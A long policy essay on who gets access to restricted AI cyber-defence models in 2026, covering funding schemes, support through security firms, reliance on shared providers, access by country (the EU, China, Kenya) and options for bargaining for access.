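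OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using the money within six months, starting in the United States. The speed makes sense if attackers will soon have similar models, but it favours organisations that are ready to start. A council that needs four months to approve a new supplier would have only two months left to use the money. The application form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee eligibility, funding or a timeline.

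OpenAI is trying to help with skills through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares warnings and offers help to thousands of American public bodies, including schools, public hospitals and utilities. An initial group will get guided training and hands-on assistance as well as the model. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. It says that teams used this support to check code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting water service. This is the most encouraging evidence that such help can lead to repairs, although OpenAI does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

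Government bodies can now get permission much more easily. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified American government body, including small towns, qualifies for Daybreak Blue at half price. GSA, the federal purchasing agency that negotiated the deal, says there is no platform fee or minimum order, which helps a town that might run only two scans a year. But Blue no longer relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, and towns that want the stronger Red tier have to apply and pay full price. In the clinic example, a 50% discount would save $500 of the $25,000 cost.

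### Help through security firms

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program gives models, threat research and on-site engineers to firms that already protect power, water and transport systems. The firms use this help to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The 11 founding partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, and specialists in industrial equipment such as Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. The program is the scheme best suited to a utility with no security staff, because the partner firm supplies access to the models and most of the skill.

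Anthropic has not, however, given the details that matter most to a poor utility. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company did not say whether partners will get the models free or who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without interrupting service. A utility that can't afford one of these firms today may be no better off. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told readers infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" and that it would begin with a small group of providers to learn what works. It had also offered models and technical support directly to more than half of the US states. Anthropic (2026) concedes that although Glasswing's partners have found many flaws, risk has not yet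 fallen enough.

Security products can reach more organisations than engineers can. In August, Anthropic began working with vendors to run Mythos 5 inside the tools customers already use. In September, OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. Customers do not need the AI developer's approval to use these products. The vendor pays for the tokens and presumably passes on the cost.

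These products do much less for organisations that have never had a security contract. OpenAI describes its partners' offerings as tools for "enterprise defenders", and Anthropic at first offered Mythos scans in Claude Security only to Enterprise plan customers. Nather criticised this pattern of designing protection for customers already above the security poverty line.

### Public money

The US government has promised to help small public bodies, but has mostly not said how much it will spend. President Trump's June order includes a clearinghouse for security flaws, which the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues count among its main measures. The clearinghouse could save a rural hospital's technician some time. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so Congress or the states would have to decide to pay for more technicians.

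Industry has asked for public money too. An August letter, which OpenAI says it joined with more than 150 organisations, called on governments to fund cyber defence and on technology companies to make AI tools that infrastructure operators can deploy, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). AI companies stand to gain from such funding because they would sell some of the tools it pays for. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, more specifically asks governments to fund "follow-through on findings as well as discovery".

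Public money seems better spent on the work that follows a scan than on the scan itself. Developers have good commercial reasons to give away scans, because a free scan uses some computing time but may win them a customer. They have much less reason to pay for the weeks of work that follow. A state could fund that work, which the companies' schemes mostly leave out, by employing ten engineers to visit its small water utilities in turn.

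### Moving to a few protected providers

Just Security expects weak organisations to move to online services run by a few large companies. If they do, they could get better protection without overcoming any of the four barriers.

Moving to a shared provider would probably make organisations safer on average. Suppose 1,000 clinics run their own booking servers, each with a 10% yearly chance of a serious break-in, so about 100 clinics suffer one every year. If they all move to one provider with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that stops the service for everybody, the average falls to ten clinics a year. But about once a century, all 1,000 clinics would lose their bookings on the same day.

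With these numbers, moving is worthwhile unless a failure does more than ten times as much harm to each clinic when the others fail too. The difference is probably not that large for appointments. Emergency departments are different, because ambulances can drive to the next hospital if one is down but may have nowhere to go if all of them are. Splitting the clinics evenly among five such providers would keep the average at ten and cut the largest single loss to 200 clinics, provided the five don't depend on the same underlying software or data centres.

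Large providers sometimes fail even when no one attacks them. The World Economic Forum describes how a configuration error at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of organisations in October 2025. Microsoft's cloud had a global outage the same month, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had one in November. Attacks on shared suppliers can also cause wide disruption. In September 2025, a fairly minor breach of check-in and boarding systems caused delays and cancellations at several European airports. A provider that holds the records of every clinic in a region is also a more attractive target than any single clinic, so its chance of a break-in may be higher than 1%.

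Moving to the cloud leaves some old weaknesses in place. A utility cannot move its pumps to the cloud, and their old controllers still need protection on site. A thief with a nurse's password can log in to a well-defended service as easily as to a badly defended one. A small customer that can't get the maker of its scanner to fix a flaw is unlikely to have much influence over Amazon, especially once changing providers would mean moving ten years of patient records.

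These drawbacks are more a reason to prepare for a provider's failure than to keep running an unpatched server on site. Only 27% of organisations in the Forum's survey simulated cyber incidents or practised recovering from them as part of managing their suppliers. When an attack took down the Japanese brewer Asahi's systems in October 2025, its staff tracked stock with pen and paper. A clinic could prepare at little expense by printing the next day's appointments every evening.

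## Which countries get access and what the others do

A clinic in Nairobi, like one in Ohio, may lack money, skilled staff, time to make repairs, or permission to use a restricted model. A developer or the US government may also deny the Nairobi clinic access because of the country it is in.

### The record from April to December 2026

Anthropic's first 50 or so partners in April were mostly American. For most of the next two months, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only known user of Mythos outside the United States, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Officials in other countries had to prepare without access to the model. In late April, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bankers to discuss the new threat, and Japan's financial regulator and banks agreed to form a working group. OpenAI approached the US government's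 closest partners first. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported in April that the company was briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that they could pass its checks for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos. It would not name them and confirmed only Australia among the new countries, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders*. The Financial Times got a list of countries from a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

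Including the United States and Britain, the list has 16 countries. About three in ten people in the world live in them, and more than half of those people live in India. The list includes no countries in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and only seven of the EU's 27 members.

Most of these countries are American allies, but Switzerland is neutral and India has no defence treaty with the United States. The location of important companies also explains part of the list. Belgium is home to Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, and Euroclear, which settles trades in shares and bonds. Both joined in June, as did the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. Anthropic said it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do, a rule that would favour rich countries even if diplomacy played no part. Neither explanation accounts for the absence of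 Taiwan, a close American partner that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The list came from one unnamed person and may be incomplete.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could get access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Britain's AI Security Institute is the only known user |
| Late April | OpenAI briefs Five Eyes governments | Officials who pass OpenAI's checks |
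| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | Selected organisations in the countries above, NATO and ENISA |
| 12 June | The US directive takes effect | Nobody, for Mythos 5; existing users keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some American organisations | Only those organisations' foreign employees |
| 1 July | Access resumes | Selected defenders |
| August | Anthropic runs its code scanner on Mythos 5 | Enterprise customers, who receive findings but cannot direct the model |
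| October | Anthropic widens its Cyber Verification Program to include Mythos | Applicants in supported countries who pass the checks |

By December 2026, foreign organisations no longer needed an invitation to apply for Mythos. But an applicant's country can still count against it, because Anthropic considers local laws when it checks applicants. The US government also helps review applicants for the top tier, so American officials have a say in whether, for example, a Brazilian power company gets that access to test its grid.

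Anthropic said in June that it intended to "expand our geographical reach much further", Cybersecurity Dive reported. It is hard to tell how far it has expanded since, because the list from that month is still the best public evidence of where the users are. The clearest change for the excluded regions is indirect. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, told readers in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* that they would reach the model through security products that hospitals, banks and utilities already use.

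### The European Union's eight weeks

No EU institution had access to Mythos between 7 April and 2 June. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* describes weeks of worry that Europe was falling behind, and a meeting at which officials urged the bloc's banks to spend drastically more on security. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for restricting access. A central banker can reasonably support that restriction and still want the banks she oversees to have the model.

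As an alternative, OpenAI promised European bodies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its more permissive model, and decided to admit the European Commission, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In late May EU officials travelled to San Francisco to discuss joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then confirmed that Anthropic would admit ENISA. OpenAI's offer may have strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, but Anthropic was already planning a large expansion, so the talks may have made little difference.

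ENISA mainly advises and coordinates. It doesn't run Europe's hospitals or write their software. Joshua Marpet, a security consultant quoted in CPO Magazine, wondered whether the agency would use Mythos to look for flaws in products that need certification under EU rules. That would be a good use, because a single fix to a product sold across the EU protects customers in all 27 countries. If ENISA only studied what the model can do, member states would gain little beyond better advice.

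Ten days after the announcement, the US directive barred foreigners from Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban included cyber defenders in partner countries. ENISA's invitation was for the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover. But each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and it isn't clear that ENISA had done so by then. When the Commerce Department relaxed the directive on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). European defenders had to wait until July for access to Mythos 5.

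The eight weeks probably did Europe only modest practical harm. Anyone there could buy GPT-5.5 from the end of April, and older models already found many of the same flaws. European banks were set back more in proving which flaws were dangerous and in knowing what was coming. The political effect may last longer, because officials saw an American company decide when the EU could begin to prepare, and then saw the American government interrupt access within days.

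### The request from a Chinese think tank

At a conference in Singapore in April, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the exchange on 12 May. American officials said it was all but certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved.

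Neither side has published evidence, but Anthropic had good grounds to refuse either way. Under China's 48-hour reporting rule, even a purely private software maker that used Mythos on its own products would usually have reported flaws to the state before customers could fix them. But the refusal also hurt Chinese defenders who have nothing to do with espionage. A hospital in Chengdu runs much of the same foreign software as a hospital in Ohio, and after the refusal it had to wait for others to fix that software.

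Anthropic could also have offered a briefing instead of the model. In mid-May it reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system and whose members include Chinese authorities. A briefing can help officials prepare their banks without giving them a tool for breaking into anyone else's, though it would not have satisfied a government that wanted the tool.

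The refusal delayed China by about seven months at most. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and British testers found it about as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos 5. The Chinese authorities then no longer needed to ask Anthropic for a model of that level.

### Kenya and the question of capacity

Kenya was not on the June list, but it takes part in an international network of governments that share information about AI risks, alongside the EU, Britain and Japan. Its draft AI policy treats dependence on big American firms as a strategic vulnerability. Nigeria and Egypt have published drafts that do the same, according to Developments Today's *A sovereignty push is colliding with infrastructure reality*.

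Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, discusses Mythos as a question of institutional capacity as well as access. If Anthropic gave Kenya access, Safaricom, the company behind the M-Pesa payment service, has engineers who could scan its code and repair it, but a county hospital with one technician could do neither. A ministry might find that a foreign contractor holds the source code of its tax system and that the contract doesn't mention security repairs. Its officials would then need lawyers and a budget before the model was useful to them.

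South Africa's experience shows that a government can lack the capacity even to write AI rules well. Its government published a draft AI policy that warned of dependence on American firms, then withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools used in drafting had invented citations. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) discusses the scandal and relays warnings that Africa risks technological subjugation. The episode is weak evidence of the skill of South Africa's security staff, who are not the people who drafted the policy, but a government that doesn't check AI-generated citations may also not check AI-generated security patches.

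Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to iAfrica. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center puts the capacity at less than 2% and adds that about 600 million Africans have no electricity. It also says that most African governments leave AI to their communications ministries rather than the president's office. This matters for access because a request from a head of government gets a quicker answer than one from a junior ministry.

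A country can make its position worse by rushing to fix it. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an essay based on research in Kenya, argues that pursuing digital sovereignty sometimes deepens the dependence it is meant to end. A government might, for example, build a national data centre to keep its records in the country, but borrow the money abroad, buy all the equipment from one foreign company and rely on that company's engineers to keep it running. It would then depend on people outside the country to repair the machines, and those people could also switch them off. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts 16 African governments that use surveillance technology from the Chinese company Huawei in their daily work, mostly through "smart city" projects.

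The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) notes that many poorer governments have high public debt and little room in their budgets for expensive AI projects. It argues that improving governance and making it easier for businesses to adopt AI is a better opportunity. For cyber defence, that would mean routine measures such as contracts that require suppliers to fix flaws and a national response team with enough staff to read the reports it receives. These measures would help Kenya whichever model it uses, and would make it a stronger applicant for access to a restricted one.

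### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed a way for countries without their own frontier AI to choose a strategy. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) bases the choice on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading systems are than models anyone can get cheaply or for free.

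The researchers call the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. In this scenario, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can easily copy, developers have learned to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has both a reason and the means to keep the best systems from foreigners, and they see the restrictions of June 2026 as an early sign of this. Another country's best option may be to control a part of the AI supply chain that the United States depends on.

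The names of the other three scenarios suggest where they belong. Applied to cyber defence alone, which is a narrower subject than Carnegie's, the scheme would look roughly like this:

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | A sensible strategy for cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Trade something the United States needs for guaranteed access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Meet the conditions for the best tier on offer, and negotiate patiently |
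| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Speed up patching everywhere, since attackers soon get each new skill |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Get cheap models into ordinary organisations |

The researchers concede that the two variables are not fully independent. If cheap models lag the best ones by six months, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, the AI Security Institute's figure, the best models can finish tasks about 2.4 times as long as cheap ones can. If the doubling time halved, the ratio would be almost 6 with the same lag. Faster progress can therefore move a country from Transform or Die towards Chokepoint World without any new restriction.

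Cyber defence seems closer to Transform or Die, because open-weight models have stayed about half a year behind the best models for most of 2026. But defenders who need the best current model already seem to face a chokepoint.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If access to the best AI models is restricted and they are much better for cyber defence than widely available ones, the Dutch government could use ASML's position to bargain for access. If the best models are only slightly better, ASML matters much less for cyber defence, because a Dutch hospital can get a good model cheaply. The government would then do better to help hospitals install updates faster.

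Kenya has no chokepoint like ASML, so in Chokepoint World it would depend on protected products from abroad and on whatever regional bodies could obtain for it. It gains most if the premium is small, because its defenders can then download a model nearly as good as the best. In every scenario it needs more people who can act on what a model finds. Carnegie is probably right that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, but most countries that are on no access list don't have one.

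### Building a model at home

Mistral AI, a French developer, began work on its own cyber model after European banks failed to get access to Mythos. The model appeals to the banks because the US government could not cut off their access to it by letter. Mistral has a commercial interest in making this argument, and its model has not been shown to match Mythos.

In an interview summarised by Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, says that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He compares this to buying a warplane, which a state wants even though it never earns its price back. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an account of the same interview, each member country would appoint one official to translate between politicians and engineers, and a company with wide autonomy would hire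 the best people and give them enormous computing power. According to the same account, the United States would probably resist, perhaps by imposing tariffs, cutting off intelligence sharing or blocking sales of Nvidia's chips.

That could make the members less safe for several years, because they could lose American threat intelligence that they use every day. Leicht's project would also be too expensive for most of the world. CircleID's *Africa's AI governance crisis is not a regulatory gap* cites an estimate of $3.49 billion for the market value of 223 data centres in 38 African countries, and the project would cost about 140 times as much.

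A joint frontier model is poor value as a way to find software flaws. A developer could train a strong open-weight model further on security work for a tiny fraction of the money, and it would probably be less than a year behind. The better arguments for Leicht's project concern the rest of the economy, but even there Leicht has argued for a cheaper option. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

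### Open-weight and Chinese models

For most excluded countries, the quickest remedy is to download an open-weight model. This requires no application, and nobody can withdraw the model afterward. A response team can also run it on its own computers, without sending details of unfixed flaws to anyone else. If the team instead uses the same model through a Chinese company's website, it sends its government's code to a firm that has to obey Chinese law.

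Few African governments have enough servers with the specialised chips needed to run a large model in their own country. They can rent servers from a cloud company, but most of the large providers are American or Chinese, and either government could order them to stop serving a customer. Renting for a week to scan one important system is still much less risky than depending on a hosted model every day, because the team can keep the findings and take the same model file to another provider if the first stops serving it.

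Downloading a Chinese model creates a weaker dependence than buying a Chinese surveillance network, because the model keeps working without further payment, whereas a city's cameras soon break if it stops paying for them. But the country still depends on Chinese developers for new versions. Moonshot and Z.ai can stop publishing weights whenever they like, or Beijing can tell them to, and a country that had built its defences around free Chinese models would then fall further behind each month.

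Competition between the United States and China gives poorer countries some room to bargain. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, describes the two as vying for influence in Africa, with different approaches to building the continent's AI capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to keep enough capacity of their own to choose, rather than try to match either country or break off useful partnerships. In cyber defence, that could mean a team that tests American and Chinese models on the same local software and keeps both working.

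The main weakness of waiting for open weights is that it gives a country no head start, because criminals can download the model on the same day.

### Bargaining for access

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the AI supply chain and aligning with the US or China. Either approach could give a country a claim to restricted models.

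Forethought expects the United States to need help from Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay ahead of China. It argues that they should give this help and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. Its essay also raises the problem of what a country like Britain could do if the United States took the help and then denied it access.

Leicht proposes threatening to slow or divert supplies such as ASML's machines. This might work in a long dispute over whether a country may have advanced AI at all, but it is badly suited to a dispute over a cyber model. The June interruption lasted less than three weeks, and a halt in deliveries of chipmaking machines would take far longer to affect what an American developer does. The threat would also invite retaliation far more damaging than the original loss. A government with leverage would do better to use it before a dispute begins,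 to obtain a specific promise, such as 60 days' notice before any hospital or power company loses access.

Alignment without such a promise offers weak protection. Britain and Canada are among the countries most closely aligned with the United States, yet the directive shut out their citizens too. In a June analysis, Chatham House warns that siding with one power does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and that hosting an ally's data centres does little for a country's cyber defence. It suggests that countries negotiate as a bloc and appeal to the companies' interest in customer trust and in avoiding system-wide disruption. This approach is less confrontational than a threat to ASML, and more countries can try it.

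### Pooling access through regional bodies

A regional agency could hold one licence for a restricted model and use it on behalf of many countries, as ENISA might for the EU. This would suit regions where no single state has enough specialists. Suppose 12 countries each have enough flaw reports to occupy one full-time expert. An expert working alone would struggle to cover nights, holidays and every kind of software, but a shared team of 12 could split shifts and include specialists in power grids and payment systems. The developer would also have to vet one organisation instead of 12.

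A regional agency would face two main obstacles. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that works for customers, so the agency would probably need Anthropic's permission to scan members' systems as well as its own. Members would also have to show the agency their weaknesses, and a government that distrusts its neighbour may not want an office in that neighbour's capital to hold a list of unfixed flaws in its border-control system. The agency could limit this problem by sending each report only to the country concerned, though its own staff would still see every report.

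Chatham House wants governments to build on the network that includes Kenya, Japan, Britain and the EU. Its members now mainly exchange information about AI risks, but they could also share warnings during an attack and support cross-border rapid response teams. Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host informal channels for governments and companies to talk in an emergency.

In October, Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). If Singapore shares what it learns, its neighbours could find out which attacks a new model makes easier, but an evaluation agreement does not provide software scans for a hospital in Jakarta or Manila.

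### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office first listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and said that others could still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

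The text opens with a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but the signatories do not promise to give any country a restricted model. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in areas such as cyber. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also support faster alerts about serious incidents.

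Sierra Leone's officials cannot test Mythos, but with comparable results from several testers they could see which attacks had become easier to carry out and which local systems to repair first. A good alert would help in the same way. It is less certain that Sierra Leone will receive one, because the signatories promise only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline.

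*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks enforcement power. That criticism is fair, and the list of signatories is as serious a problem as the wording. The United States, which cut off foreign users in June, did not sign and so has not promised to avoid doing it again. Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish some of the models that poorer countries are most likely to use, did not sign either. The declaration recognises the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models, but its signatories can do little about it.

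An agreement about software flaws would be more useful to excluded countries than one about models, and it would not require anyone to share a restricted model. Developers could promise to tell a country's national response team when they find a serious flaw in software that the country's hospitals or banks depend on, and governments could promise to give notice before they interrupt access.

### Should allies come first?

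The security argument for starting with allies is that a state loses control of a capability once it spreads. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that if governments expect advanced AI to bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps through cyberattacks, they will try to limit what rivals know about their systems, and will therefore guard those systems from third parties too. Close allies are also easier to start with because they already have vetted staff and secure ways to exchange secrets, and their police will cooperate if somebody sells an account.

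Part of this is really an argument for limiting the number of members. If each member organisation had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200, even if all of them were American. The only widely reported leak of Mythos access so far began with a data breach at an American supplier. Justifying a country's exclusion requires showing that its organisations are riskier than existing members. That is easy to argue for a company that Chinese law can compel to help the state, but much harder for a Chilean hospital network that meets the same security requirements as one in Texas.

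The argument against exclusion is that countries share software, so a flaw that begins in one country may do the most damage in another. NotPetya, the Russian attack of 2017, entered through an update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes, and then spread abroad. Ukraine is not on the June 2026 list. The attackers had broken into the program maker's update system, so scanning the code alone might not have stopped them, but better defences at that one small Ukrainian firm would have saved other countries billions.

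Attackers can also use badly defended computers in one country to reach targets in another. The CircleID essay points out that a state can't prevent harmful operations from its territory if it can't detect them, and concludes that helping it build that capacity is "not charity".

Whether countries with access should admit another can depend on whose losses they count. Suppose admitting a country would prevent 100 break-ins a year, five of which would have spread to countries that already have access. Admission also carries a 1% chance of a leak that would cause 300 break-ins in those countries. They would avoid five break-ins and suffer an expected three, so admitting the country is in their own interest. If the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss rises to six, and a government that counts only its own side's losses will refuse, even though this allows 100 break-ins to avoid an expected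 six.

These numbers are invented, but they show why sharing findings is a good compromise. A Kenyan response team that receives a flaw report and a patch gets much of the benefit and has no account that someone could steal. The insiders' remaining risk is that someone misuses that one report before the repair is complete. Giving allies the model first is easier to defend than giving them its findings first.

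Excluding a friendly country is easiest to justify in the first few months. Once an open-weight model of similar ability is available, keeping it out does little to protect the countries that have access.
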